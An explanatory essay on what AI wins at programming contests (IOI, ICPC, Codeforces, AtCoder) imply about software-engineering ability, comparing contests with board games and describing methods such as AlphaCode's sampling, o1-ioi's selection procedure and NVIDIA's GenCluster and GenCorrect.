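# Competitive Programming and Software Engineering: What Contest Results Show About AI Capability

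## Contest problems, repository work, and what makes a task closed

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs to solve stated algorithmic problems under limits of time and memory. A program called the judge runs each submission on hidden tests and returns a verdict or a score. Software engineering is the broader trade of building and maintaining programs that other people use, and much of it consists of changing existing code. AI systems now beat the best human contestants at competitive programming. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports an unofficial run that outscored every human contestant on the problems of the 2026 informatics olympiad. How much such a result implies about AI's ability in software engineering depends partly on what kind of task a contest problem is.

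### How the contests work

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly world contest for school students, who compete individually. Under the 2025 contest rules, they have five hours on each of two days to solve three tasks. Each task is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks that typically pose the same problem with smaller or simpler inputs. A program's score on a subtask is its score on the worst test case, so one failed test can reduce the subtask score to zero. The judge keeps the best result for each subtask across all submissions. A contestant whose first program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks, and whose second earns 0 and 40, ends with 70. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per task. After each submission, they see their score on every subtask and why a test failed, such as a wrong output or a timeout, but never the test data. Roughly the top twelfth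 of contestants win gold medals.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives university teams of three one computer and five hours to work on ten or more problems. The ICPC counted 60,948 students in the regional rounds before the 2026 World Finals. Judges accept or reject each program, with no partial credit. The team that solves the most problems wins, and the lowest total time breaks ties. Each rejected attempt at a problem the team later solves adds 20 minutes, so a team that solves a problem at minute 50 after two rejected attempts adds 90 minutes to its total.

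Codeforces is a website that runs contests year-round and rates its users. Educational Round 170 had a common format, in which contestants get two hours to solve six or seven problems and ten penalty minutes for each wrong submission before the right one (awoo, 2024). For twelve hours afterwards, anyone may "hack" another contestant's program by finding an input that breaks it.

AtCoder, a Japanese site, runs algorithm contests and heuristic contests. The algorithm contests resemble those on Codeforces. According to AtCoder's *Post Archive*, the first Grand Contest had six tasks in 110 minutes, with points for each task and five penalty minutes per wrong attempt to break ties. In the heuristic contests, as atcoder_official describes them, the best possible answer is hard to find, and contestants compete to find a better answer than their rivals. Many of the problems come from industry, such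 as routing deliveries or scheduling crews. In the 39th heuristic contest, contestants drew a polygon with horizontal and vertical sides on a map of fish, and gained points for each mackerel inside it and lost points for each sardine. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a program that has two seconds to solve this problem. It joins promising rectangles, then moves, shrinks and replaces them by simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse step to avoid getting stuck.

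The heuristic contests also vary far more in length. *ALE-Bench* (2025) lists short contests that mostly last four hours and long ones that run from 199 to 367 hours, or about eight to fifteen days. Contestants in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* had ten hours for a single problem, with no penalty for resubmitting but a wait of at least five minutes between attempts. The test inputs stay private, although contestants know how they are generated, as *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (2024) explains.

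### A contest problem, from statement to verdict

According to *AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a contest statement usually contains a description, exact input and output formats, worked samples, the permitted range of the data, and limits on time and memory. Problem 1324D on Codeforces, "Pair of Topics", is a typical easy case. Each topic i has an interest value a_i for the teacher and b_i for the students. The program must count the pairs of topics that interest the teacher more than the students, meaning those with a_i + a_j > b_i + b_j. There can be up to 200,000 topics, and the program has two seconds to run.

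The obvious method checks every pair. With n = 200,000 there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 2 × 10^10. A judge's machine runs roughly 10^8 to 10^9 simple steps a second, so this would take between twenty seconds and a few minutes. The judge would reject the method as too slow, even though it is correct.

A better method starts by rewriting the condition, as *New solution for problem 1324_D( Pair of Topics)* (Thrb_73, 2026) does. Let d_i = a_i − b_i. A pair then counts exactly when d_i + d_j > 0, so the program needs only one list. It sorts that list and places one pointer at the smallest value and another at the largest. If these two values add up to more than zero, so does the largest value paired with any value between the pointers, because those values are no smaller than the smallest. The program can count all of these pairs at once and move the upper pointer down. If the sum is zero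 or less, the smallest value has no partner left, and the program moves the lower pointer up.

Suppose the differences are 0, 3, −2, 5 and −1. Sorted, they are −2, −1, 0, 3, 5. The sum −2 + 5 is positive, so 5 pairs with all four other values. The sum −2 + 3 is also positive, so 3 pairs with the three values below it. Neither −2 + 0 nor −1 + 0 is positive, so there are no more pairs and the answer is 7. Sorting takes about n log₂ n steps, which is about 3.5 × 10^6 for n = 200,000, and the two-pointer pass adds at most n more. The program finishes in a fraction of a second.

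An experienced contestant infers the method from the input limits before considering the topic. If n were at most 2,000, there would be only about two million pairs, and a program could check each one. A limit of 200,000 makes that too slow and suggests sorting or something equally fast. IOI subtasks often use this difference, giving part of the points for a slow method on small inputs and the rest for the fast one. The limits also affect the choice of variable type. The count can reach 2 × 10^10, but an ordinary 32-bit integer holds only about 2 × 10^9, so a program that uses one for the count fails on a large test even if its method is right.

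The judge checks nothing beyond this. Thrb_73's own program repeatedly splits the list in half and sorts at each level, which takes about 6 × 10^7 steps by the same arithmetic. That also fits into two seconds. Its writer concedes that cleaner solutions exist, but they would earn no extra credit.

### A repository issue, from report to release

A repository is the shared store of a project's code and its history, and an issue is a report or request filed there. In March 2022 a user filed an issue with Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Astropy lets users join small mathematical models side by side into larger ones, and its function `separability_matrix` returns a table of which outputs depend on which inputs. The user had joined a sky projection, which turns two pixel coordinates into two sky coordinates, to two straight-line models. When the user joined all three in a single chain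 (projection & line & line), the table correctly showed that each line depended only on its own input. When the user first joined the two lines and then attached the pair to the projection, the table showed each line depending on both lines' inputs, even though the two combinations were mathematically the same. The user wrote that this felt like a bug but that they might be missing something.

This report is excellent by the standards of issue trackers, and it includes a few lines of code that anyone can run. But it describes a symptom without a cause, and it doesn't establish whether the library or the user is at fault. Somebody has to settle that before looking for the faulty code. The user called a short function that passes the model to a second function, which works down through the nested parts and combines their tables, using a different helper for each way of joining models. The helper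 for side-by-side joining copied the left part's table but filled the right part's block with ones, as if every output there depended on every input. That is true of most simple models. Python groups a chain from the left, so the right part of a chain is always a simple model, and the bug appears only when somebody puts a compound model there. The fix replaces the number 1 with the variable that holds the right part's table.

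That fix is one line of code, but the job involves more than writing it. The change has to leave the function's other results as they were, because other software calls the function and relies on them, including gwcs, a library for the coordinate systems of telescope images. The fix came with new test cases for nested models, and the older cases still had to pass. In Astropy, as in most large open-source projects, a contributor sends a change as a pull request, an automatic service runs the test suite, and a maintainer reads the code and may ask for revisions before merging it. A release then carries the fix to users. Anyone who rewrites the module years later has to preserve the corrected behaviour or have a reason to change it.

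A lot of repository work is even less like a contest problem than this. A request to make an export "faster", or to let some customers see things that others can't, may take days of discussion before anyone can write a test for it.

### Seven tests for a closed task

A task is closed when somebody has fixed the specification, the permitted actions and the success test in advance, and the result has no effects that count outside the task. Seven narrower tests let readers apply this definition to particular cases.

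| Test | "Pair of Topics" | The Astropy issue |
|---|---|---|
| Complete statement | Yes: it defines a good pair, the formats and the limits | In part: one example of a wrong result, no cause, some doubt whether it is a bug |
| Bounded inputs | Yes: at most 200,000 topics | No: any model that a user can build |
| Fixed resources | Yes: two seconds and a set amount of memory | No: any tools, and as much time as the contributor will give |
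| Automatic verdict | Yes: hidden tests decide | In part: the test suite runs by itself, but a maintainer decides |
| Short episode | Yes: minutes within one contest | No: review, release and upkeep follow the fix |
| Nobody to consult | Yes: contestants may not seek help with the solution | No: the reporter and the maintainers can answer questions |
| Result discarded after judging | Yes | No: users and other packages run the code |

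None of the seven concerns difficulty. Wang and colleagues set aside a class of contest problems that no human contestant solved during the competition, and those are as closed as the easy one above. However hard the problem, contestants have an assurance that a solution exists. ICPC judges solve every World Finals problem beforehand in at least two groups of programming languages. According to Łącki's *ISC procedures and policies* (2022), the IOI organisers screen out proposals that arrive without an intended solution. A maintainer with a strange bug report has no such assurance, and the right response may be to change nothing.

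In a contest, the automatic verdict defines success. If a wrong program earns points because the tests are weak, Łącki writes, that alone is not sufficient reason to change the tests or judge the program again. Judging itself needs no human, but writing good tests and enforcing the rules around them take a good deal of human work. When Wang and colleagues used software to generate tests for their benchmark, those tests caught 89.9% of the wrong programs in their collection, and the team recruited 67 experienced contestants to write inputs that would defeat the rest. The IOI also forbids contestants to work out the hidden test data and fit their code to it, a rule that people have to enforce.

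Contests differ in how closed they are. IOI contestants can ask the scientific committee questions, but it answers only "yes", "no", "no comment" or "invalid question". ICPC contestants can discuss the problems with two team-mates. AtCoder's long heuristic contests are too long to count as short episodes, and their problems have no known best answer, but the problem statement is complete and a program computes the score.

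A benchmark builder can also turn repository work into a closed task. The builder freezes the code as it stood before a fix, provides the text of the issue, runs the project's tests on the answer and then discards the answer. SWE-bench, a benchmark that includes this Astropy issue, works roughly this way. A high score on it is evidence of skill with large existing codebases, which contests don't test. It is much weaker evidence of skill with unclear requests, review and maintenance, because the builder has removed them.

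### Ratings, pass rates and rewards

A fixed verdict makes it easy to turn performance into numbers. The best known is the Codeforces rating, which resembles the Elo rating of chess players. The site's founder, who posts as MikeMirzayanov, explained when he introduced it that two contestants' ratings give the probability that one will place above the other. For contestants A and B with ratings Ra and Rb, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, give the formula as

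P(A places above B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

If A has 1900 points and B has 1500, the exponent is −1, and the probability that A finishes ahead of B is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Adding up such probabilities over the whole field gives an expected place. Against 1,000 rivals rated 1500, A should expect about 91 to finish ahead, and A's rating goes up if fewer do.

To rate an AI system, researchers find the rating at which its actual place would be the expected one. A system that finished behind only ten of those 1,000 rivals would be rated about 2300. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) pooled several contests and chose the rating that made the observed places most likely.

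These ratings are less reliable than they look. Zheng and colleagues tested five models on recent Codeforces contests and varied details that papers tend to leave out. Submitting a model's failed attempts before its successful one, instead of after it, moved the rating by up to 394 points. Changing the division moved a single model's rating by up to 1,122 points, although a contestant whose skill could be captured by one number would get about the same rating in any division. Repeating the same contests moved one model's average by 349 points. The 394-point figure is the gap between the best and worst possible orders, and the team judged programs with tests that a language model had generated, so ordinary errors may well be smaller. Still, a difference of 100 or 200 points between ratings from different papers means little.

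Benchmarks of contest problems and of repository work often report pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt. Ficek and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 runs on the twelve ICPC problems of 2025. Pass@1 is stricter than an IOI score, which can draw on 50 submissions per task.

The judge is also useful in training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on worked examples, such as contest problems with the reasoning written out. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes its own attempts and an automatic check determines the reward. Ficek and colleagues compiled and ran each program and gave a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less, so the model learned from a problem only when some of its attempts succeeded and others failed.

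Contest problems therefore supply millions of rewards, while a maintainer's judgement of a pull request takes much more time and effort to collect. This gives developers a reason to train on tasks that are easy to check, but the benefit outside contests depends on transfer, meaning that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. To measure transfer, we need to know how much a system that improves at contest problems also improves at repository work, and whether the first improvement causes the second or the two merely occur together. If there is little transfer, training on contest problems may do little for software engineering, much as training on board games may do little for strategy outside them.

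## How far contest programming resembles a board game

Programs have played chess better than any human for decades, but this has not made them useful for military strategy. Sceptics about contest results often argue that contest programming is to software engineering as chess or Go is to strategy, so a machine can master contests and remain weak at engineering. Much of this analogy can be tested by comparing what each task demands, without looking at any scores.

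### How Deep Blue and AlphaZero played

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) set out the basic method before any computer could play a full game. He chose chess because its permitted moves and its goal are sharply defined. Once the players have drawn colours, chance plays no part, and each player sees every move the other makes. Every position is therefore either a forced win for one side or a draw with best play. A machine could in principle find out which by following every line of play to its end. But a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 10^3 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives about 10^120, too many for any computer to work through.

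Shannon proposed that a chess program look a few moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions it reaches. His rough formula gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, adds small amounts for mobility and sound pawn structure, and subtracts the opponent's total. The program assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. If White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies leave positions worth +1, −7 and −6 to White, the program plays the first.

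Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used the same idea on a very large scale. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe a system of 480 special-purpose chess chips. In its longer searches during the match, it examined an average of 126 million positions a second. A three-minute search covered every line to a depth of about twelve single moves and followed forcing sequences further. The chips could detect about 8,000 features of a position, such as a rook on an open file, and the team set most of the weights by hand. Grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and databases covered all endgames with five or fewer pieces. An earlier version had lost to Kasparov in 1996, and the team spent most of the time between the matches on the evaluation function, though very little of that work would have helped anyone build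 a machine for another game.

AlphaZero, built by the AI laboratory DeepMind, started with no chess knowledge beyond the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a neural network that takes a position and returns two things: a probability p for each move, and a forecast v of the final result. Before each move in training, a search runs 800 simulated continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and that it has seldom tried. The share of visits each move receives gives an improved set of probabilities, π, from which the program picks its move. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules then supply the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

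l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

If the network forecast 0.2 for a player who went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and training moves the forecast towards 1. The second term pulls the network's initial move probabilities towards those the search produced, so the next search has a better starting point. The last term discourages large parameters.

AlphaZero depends on exact rules to work out which position follows each move, when a game has ended and who won. These rules let it generate its own experience by playing against itself. It played 44 million games of chess this way in nine hours of training, or about 1,400 a second. Because the same network played both sides, the opponent improved as fast as the learner. The finished program searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, and lost none of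 their 100 games.

The same algorithm also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The method was therefore general, although each trained player was narrow. When people claim that a game-playing success carried over to something else, it matters a good deal whether they mean the method or the trained player.

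### What strategy adds

Shannon hoped that a chess program would lead to machines for harder problems, including strategic decisions in "simplified military operations". How closely such operations resemble chess depends on how much they are simplified. Shannon notes that chess differs from Kriegspiel, a variant in which the players cannot see each other's pieces. Commanders have at least that difficulty, since they rarely know where all the enemy's forces are or what the enemy intends. Even Kriegspiel is simpler than war, because it has fixed rules and a definite winner.

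Wars often lack both an agreed result and a way to replay them. In June 1950 the United Nations aimed to repel North Korea's invasion of the South. By October its forces were advancing north to unify the country, and after China entered the war they settled for an armistice near the original line. The aim changed twice in about a year, and people still dispute whether the outcome was a success. Nobody could score that war as a win, draw or loss (a z of 1, 0 or −1) in a way all sides would accept, or replay it 44 million times to learn which decisions mattered. A simulator would help only to the extent that its designers had modelled the war accurately.

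Software engineering has milder versions of the same troubles. Harvard Edge's *Week 3* (2025), a set of university course notes, describes production code that dozens of people have written over years, on assumptions nobody documented. Customers change their minds, and a user and a maintainer can disagree about whether a behaviour is a bug. This half of the analogy is fairly sound, but the claim that contests resemble board games is weaker.

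### Four kinds of task compared

Algorithmic and heuristic contests differ enough to need separate columns.

| | Board game | Algorithmic contest | Heuristic contest | Repository work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | The same in every game | New in every problem, but complete | New in every problem, but complete | Partly unwritten, and open to change |
| Goal | Win | A program that is right on every permitted input | The highest score; the best possible is unknown | A change that users need and maintainers accept |
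| Verdict | Exact, from the rules | Hidden tests, which can miss errors | A computed score on private inputs | Tests, then human judgement |
| Practice problems | Unlimited, through self-play | People write most of them | People write the problem; software generates endless inputs | Plenty of past changes, but each needs its own working setup |
| Horizon | One game | Minutes or hours | Hours to about two weeks | Days to years |
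| Effects outside the task | None | None | None | Other people and programs rely on the result |

The two kinds of contest differ most clearly in their practice problems. One example is the stage-lighting problem from AtCoder's 2026 heuristic final, which the Korean data journalist 안 describes in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*. Contestants place mirrors, beam splitters and absorbing blocks on a stage of 20 by 20 squares. They must produce 100 target levels of brightness with at most 200 changes of parts, so they cannot build a new layout for every target. A contestant who has written a simulator of the stage can generate as many new sets of targets as they like and score every attempt exactly, which makes the problem close to a single-player board game for the length of one contest.

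A solution to an algorithmic problem is harder to check than the result of a board game, because contestants can generate test inputs but also need the correct outputs. A slow, obviously correct program can often produce these for small inputs, but it may be far too slow for large ones.

### Where the comparison holds

An automated contest judge's verdict serves the same purpose in training as the result of a game. Both signals take little effort to produce, and neither requires a person to assess the quality of the play or the code. The chess result is more reliable, because the rules define checkmate exactly, whereas a wrong program can pass weak tests. Still, the two signals are much closer to each other in reliability than either is to a maintainer's opinion.

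Contests are also repeatable. A researcher can give a model the same problem a thousand times, and nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. A company can't rerun the last three years to find out whether a different database design would have served it better.

Like chess players, Codeforces users have ratings, and AtCoder invites its twelve highest-scoring contestants to each division of its World Tour Finals. "Better than the best human" therefore has a fairly definite meaning in both chess and contest programming. Software engineers have no comparable ranking. Two excellent engineers may work on systems so different that nobody could sensibly rank them, so it is hard even to say what it would mean for an AI system to surpass the best engineer.

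Contests, like games before them, attracted AI developers early because these similarities make progress easy to produce and see. We can infer little from the similarities about how much else a winning system can do, because that depends on what each new problem requires of a solver.

### Where it breaks down

Winning a programming contest requires some generality, at least across algorithmic problems, that winning at chess does not. The rules of chess are the same in every game, and people encoded them for AlphaZero in advance, down to a list of 4,672 possible moves. A contest solver gets a page of prose about fish, reservoirs or stage lights and has to work out the underlying mathematical problem by itself. A system that could handle only last year's problems would score close to zero this year, just as a chess network fails at Go.

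The answers also differ, because a chess move has no meaning outside the game, while a contest solution is a program in C++ or Python, the languages in which people write browsers and the Astropy library. Producing one requires knowledge of how the language handles memory, integers and input, though contests test only part of that knowledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) quotes the contestant Psyho as saying that the problems in AtCoder's on-site algorithm finals take a great deal of thought but are relatively easy to implement. Moving a payment system to a new database, by contrast, is hard to implement.

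Contest programming also lacks an opponent who responds to each move. Contestants race against each other but, apart from "hacks" on Codeforces, cannot interfere with each other. The tests partly play the role of an opponent, since a correct program must handle the worst input that the statement permits, and problem setters look for such inputs. But the setters finish their work before the contest starts and don't adapt to the contestant. This removes some of the difficulty of chess, but also the self-play that trained AlphaZero, in which a player's practice automatically gets harder as the player improves. A stronger contest solver doesn't automatically get harder problems, because somebody has to write each one, solve it and prepare tests. Developers can ask models to write problems too, but a new problem is of little use in training without a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong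 ones.

The last difference matters most for the analogy. Engineers sort lists, search graphs and schedule work under limits of time and memory, so contest skills have direct practical uses that chess moves lack. An agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI has won an AtCoder heuristic contest that simulated a factory with several levels of production. Aliyeva (2026) reports in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* that the agent's method estimated the value of production units not yet in use, which helped it escape plans that looked good only in the short run. A production planner could already use that idea, but would also have to find out how the real factory behaves, which the contest statement had specified.

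The board-game analogy therefore makes contests look more remote from engineering than they are. Contest programming is part of software engineering in a way that chess is not part of war. How large a part varies with the job. Someone who builds a route planner needs algorithms every week, whereas the Astropy repair needed one changed line and a good understanding of how several functions fitted together.

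### What people conclude from contest wins

Some commentators group programming with chess as something machines have mastered. After OpenAI's result at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, Romero (2025), in *A Tandem of GPT-5 And [Mystery Model] Has Beaten the Best Human*, wrote that it had brought coding closer to chess, "right under the mantle of 'solved categories'". 안 places the 2026 AtCoder finals in a line with Deep Blue's win and the 2016 victory of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) says that people have probably had their last realistic chance of winning such an event, but that human programmers aren't obsolete yet.

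Chess remains unsolved in the strict sense, because nobody has proved which of Shannon's categories the opening position belongs to. If "solved" means only that machines beat the best people, the word can apply to contests, because they have a clear human ranking. But unlike chess, whose rules are fixed, a contest can get harder every year. OpenAI's system took nearly six hours and made five wrong submissions before solving one problem in the 2026 algorithm final, 안 reports. Next year's setters can write a harder one, as long as they can solve it themselves.

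The larger problem is generalizing from contests to "coding". Romero is more careful than his phrase suggests. He ranks coding one level below fields like chess, where a human partner only hinders the machine. He also objects to calling a system general when its best results are very high but its worst remain low. The comparison of tasks doesn't show that a system that wins contests can handle the parts of programming where the goal is unclear.

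Others hold that contests are a poor proxy for production software. According to TechSpot, Bartek Klin, an Oxford computer scientist who coaches ICPC teams, told reporters that contests reward speed under pressure, while the hardest real-life problems take half a year of thought. Harvard Edge reports a talk by Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, who wants benchmarks to be challenging, verifiable and useful. According to its notes, contest benchmarks are not useful because they measure abilities that do not transfer to real engineering. Contest systems can generate huge numbers of candidate programs and keep those that pass, but engineers have no simple test for whether an architectural decision was right.

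Klin is right about horizon, since even the longest heuristic contests end after about two weeks with a score. Harvard Edge is right about architecture too, but its argument is weaker for bug fixes, where a project's test suite can reject bad candidates much as a contest judge does. SWE-bench relies on test suites in this way. Comparing tasks cannot establish that contest abilities don't transfer, because that is a claim about cause and effect. Two tasks may look quite different and still draw on the same skill, such as keeping track of what a long program will do. Only training experiments can show whether this is true of contest programming and software engineering.

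AI developers tend to favour a third view, in which contests test general reasoning. Google DeepMind (2022) presented AlphaCode, its first contest system, as evidence that deep learning could handle tasks that require critical thinking. Google's *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) refers to "abstract problem solving". Heng-Tze Cheng, a research director at DeepMind, calls competitive programming "the ultimate thinking game", TechSpot reports, because contestants must develop new approaches instead of recalling answers. His colleague Quoc Le expects the progress to carry over into science and engineering. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad is more reserved. In TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest*, he calls the discovery of new knowledge the true milestone.

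Cheng is right that fresh problems in ordinary language limit what a system can achieve by memory alone, which would not apply to chess, although many of these problems combine known techniques. But people have been wrong before about which tasks need thought, so a task's difficulty for people is weak evidence about what a machine needs in order to do it. Shannon expected that a strong chess machine would force us either to accept that machines can think or to narrow what we mean by thinking, and many people chose to narrow it. The Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2* concludes from Deep Blue's brute-force search that top-level chess required little intelligence. Harvard Edge similarly calls the apparent creativity of contest systems a very sophisticated form of search.

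There is better evidence that the methods behind game-playing programs can spread to other fields. Google DeepMind (2026) describes AlphaProof, which combined language models with AlphaZero's learning and search algorithms to prove formal mathematical statements. Together with a geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The method carried over to mathematics, although the trained chess and Go players did not. It had relied on automatic checking in games, and a computer can also check a formal proof line by line. A good test provides a similar check for a bug fix, but a request to make a product "easier to use" can't be checked this way until somebody decides what would count.

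## Contest results from AlphaCode to 2026 and the methods behind them

Contest systems improved because a computer could check their work, as it could for AlphaZero. They went from about average on Codeforces in 2022 to first place in several elite contests in 2026. Models became more likely to write a correct program in one attempt, and developers found better ways to pick out a correct program from among many wrong ones.

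### AlphaCode and the arithmetic of sampling

AlphaCode (2022) used a language model to write a very large number of programs for each problem, then submitted ten. To choose them, the system ran each program on the worked samples in the problem statement and discarded any that gave a wrong answer. It ran the rest on further inputs and grouped the programs whose outputs all matched. Programs in the same group probably share an idea or a mistake, so submitting two of them wastes an attempt. The system then ranked the groups and submitted programs from the highest-ranked ones.

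*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaCode generated about 100,000 programs per problem and placed within the top 54% of Codeforces contestants. AlphaCode 2, released in 2023, used a stronger model, generated up to a million programs per problem and ranked candidates with a learned score. It did better than 85% of contestants. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* instead gives up to a million programs per problem for both systems. Both were specialised systems, trained or engineered for contests.

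These numbers look wasteful, but a short calculation explains them. Suppose a model writes a correct program once in 1,000 attempts, so p = 0.001, and the attempts are independent. The chance that k attempts include at least one correct program is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For k = 10 this is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%, and for k = 1,000 it is about 63%. With an equally good model, therefore, a system that submits ten programs blindly will almost always fail, while one that writes 1,000 and can recognise a correct one will succeed more often than not.

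With unlimited submissions, a system could find any correct program in its pool by submitting everything, but contests limit or penalise submissions, so it has to narrow the pool first. Suppose that testing programs on the worked samples eliminates 99% of the wrong ones. If a pool of 1,000 contains one correct program, about ten wrong ones also survive, and ten submissions chosen at random from these eleven include the correct one about 91% of the time. Grouping programs by behaviour improves the odds further if several of the wrong ones make the same mistake. Neither step helps if the pool contains no correct program. When only one attempt in a million is right, 1,000 attempts include a correct program about 0.1% of the time.

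### o1-ioi at the 2024 olympiad

OpenAI measured the gap between writing a correct program and picking it out from a model's other attempts. It started with o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long chain of text before answering. OpenAI trained o1 further on hard programming problems, emphasising C++ and the submission format of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The resulting system, o1-ioi, attempted the 2024 IOI under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants.

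The team designed the whole selection procedure by hand. They split every problem into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 candidate programs. The paper gives this number per subtask in one place and per problem in another. The model also wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input respects the limits in the problem statement. The team kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, and collected 256 inputs for each subtask. They then grouped candidates that gave identical outputs on all 256.

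Each group's score rose with a learned estimate of its quality and fell with failures on the public or generated tests and with each earlier submission from the group. The system then submitted programs for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest. Once it had solved an easy subtask, it could use that solution to check candidates for a harder one that included the same inputs. A candidate that gave different outputs from the accepted program on those inputs was almost certainly wrong.

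Submitting 50 random programs per problem from the candidate pool would have earned o1-ioi 156 points on average. With its selection procedure it scored 213, which put it in the 49th percentile of contestants. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. Perfect selection would therefore have scored about 206 points more than random selection, and the actual procedure gained 57 of those points, a little over a quarter. The other 238 points available in the contest required programs that o1-ioi had not written. Samadi and colleagues credit o1-ioi with a gold medal, but it reached that score only under a submission limit 200 times the official one.

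OpenAI also simulated Codeforces contests from December 2023 and 2024, which shows how much training and selection each contributed.

| System | Estimated rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a model without long reasoning | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi without selection | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
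| o1-ioi with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, an early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

The extra contest training added 134 points to o1's rating. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests, the simplest check, added another 285, and the rest of the selection procedure, which was more sophisticated, added 122. OpenAI ran every system through the same contests, so these differences are more trustworthy than differences between ratings from separate papers.

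### How o3 checks its own programs

OpenAI's next model, o3, was a general-purpose model that wasn't specialized for contests. It had more reinforcement learning than o1 and didn't use o1-ioi's hand-built selection. During that training, it learned a technique that human contestants also use. When an answer is hard to verify, o3 often writes a second program that is slow but simple enough to trust, and compares the two programs' outputs on small inputs.

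On "Pair of Topics", for example, the slow program would test every pair directly. Given the five differences used earlier, it would return 7, and the fast two-pointer program should do the same. Running both on a few thousand small random lists would quickly expose many logic errors, such as counting pairs that add up to exactly zero. It would miss errors that appear only on large inputs, such as a 32-bit counter that overflows when there are too many pairs.

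OpenAI later ran o3 on the 2024 IOI problems. The contest was already over, but the run kept to its limit of 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 395.64 points, about 35 above the gold threshold. OpenAI generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation, so o3 still relied on sampling and a very simple selection rule that people had chosen. This version's training data ended before the contest, and OpenAI did not find the problems when it searched that data.

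The model now did much of the checking that the harness (the software that runs a model's code and manages its attempts) had done for o1-ioi. It learned to compare a fast program with a slow one because reinforcement learning rewarded correct programs, and this comparison makes a correct final answer more likely.

### GenCluster and GenCorrect

OpenAI has published little about its later contest systems, but NVIDIA has described its methods in much more detail. Its first method, GenCluster, used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. Samadi and colleagues generated 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 IOI and grouped them by output, much as OpenAI had done with o1-ioi.

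The groups of programs then competed in a tournament, each represented by its program with the longest reasoning. Each group played ten matches against randomly chosen opponents, and in every match the model compared the two programs and picked the one it judged better. The submissions came from the groups with the most wins. This method scored 446.75, above the gold threshold of 438.3, whereas random selection from the same pool scored 300.10.

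Several simpler rules did little or no better than chance. Submitting from the largest groups first scored 299.87, and a majority vote over outputs scored 314.22. Most programs for a hard problem are wrong, so a vote can favour a common mistake. Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning scored only 277.36, although OpenAI had used nearly the same rule successfully with o3. Longer reasoning is evidently not a reliable sign of correctness for every model. A larger pool of candidates helped more. GenCluster scored only 332.27 with 50 candidates per subtask instead of 5,000.

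NVIDIA's next method, GenCorrect, learns from the judge's scores during the contest. Ficek and colleagues ran it for five rounds on each IOI problem, with four steps per round:

1. The model writes up to 200 candidate programs, and the system discards those that do not compile.
2. The system selects ten that differ from each other as much as possible.
3. It submits these ten and records the score on every subtask.
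4. It gives the model the best scores so far and three earlier programs, and the next round begins.

Five rounds of ten submissions use up the official limit of 50.

For the second step, the system measures how similar each candidate c is to every program z that it has already chosen, and adds the candidate whose nearest chosen program is furthest away:

c_next = arg max over c of ( min over z of [1 − sim(c, z)] )

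Suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.9 to its nearest chosen program and another has 0.4. Their distances are 0.1 and 0.6, so the system chooses the second. It repeats this until it has chosen ten programs, groups each remaining candidate with the nearest of them, and submits the most promising program from each group.

With feedback, the score of Ficek and colleagues' larger model, Ultra-CC, on the 2025 IOI rose from an average of 343.9 points after one round to 502.0 after five. Their smaller model, Nano-CC, scored 130 before contest training, 280 after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, 291 after reinforcement learning, and 468 with GenCorrect. GenCorrect added 177 points to its score and reinforcement learning only 11, although fine-tuning had left reinforcement learning less room for improvement. About 108 of the 177 points came after the first round, once the model could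 use the judge's scores.

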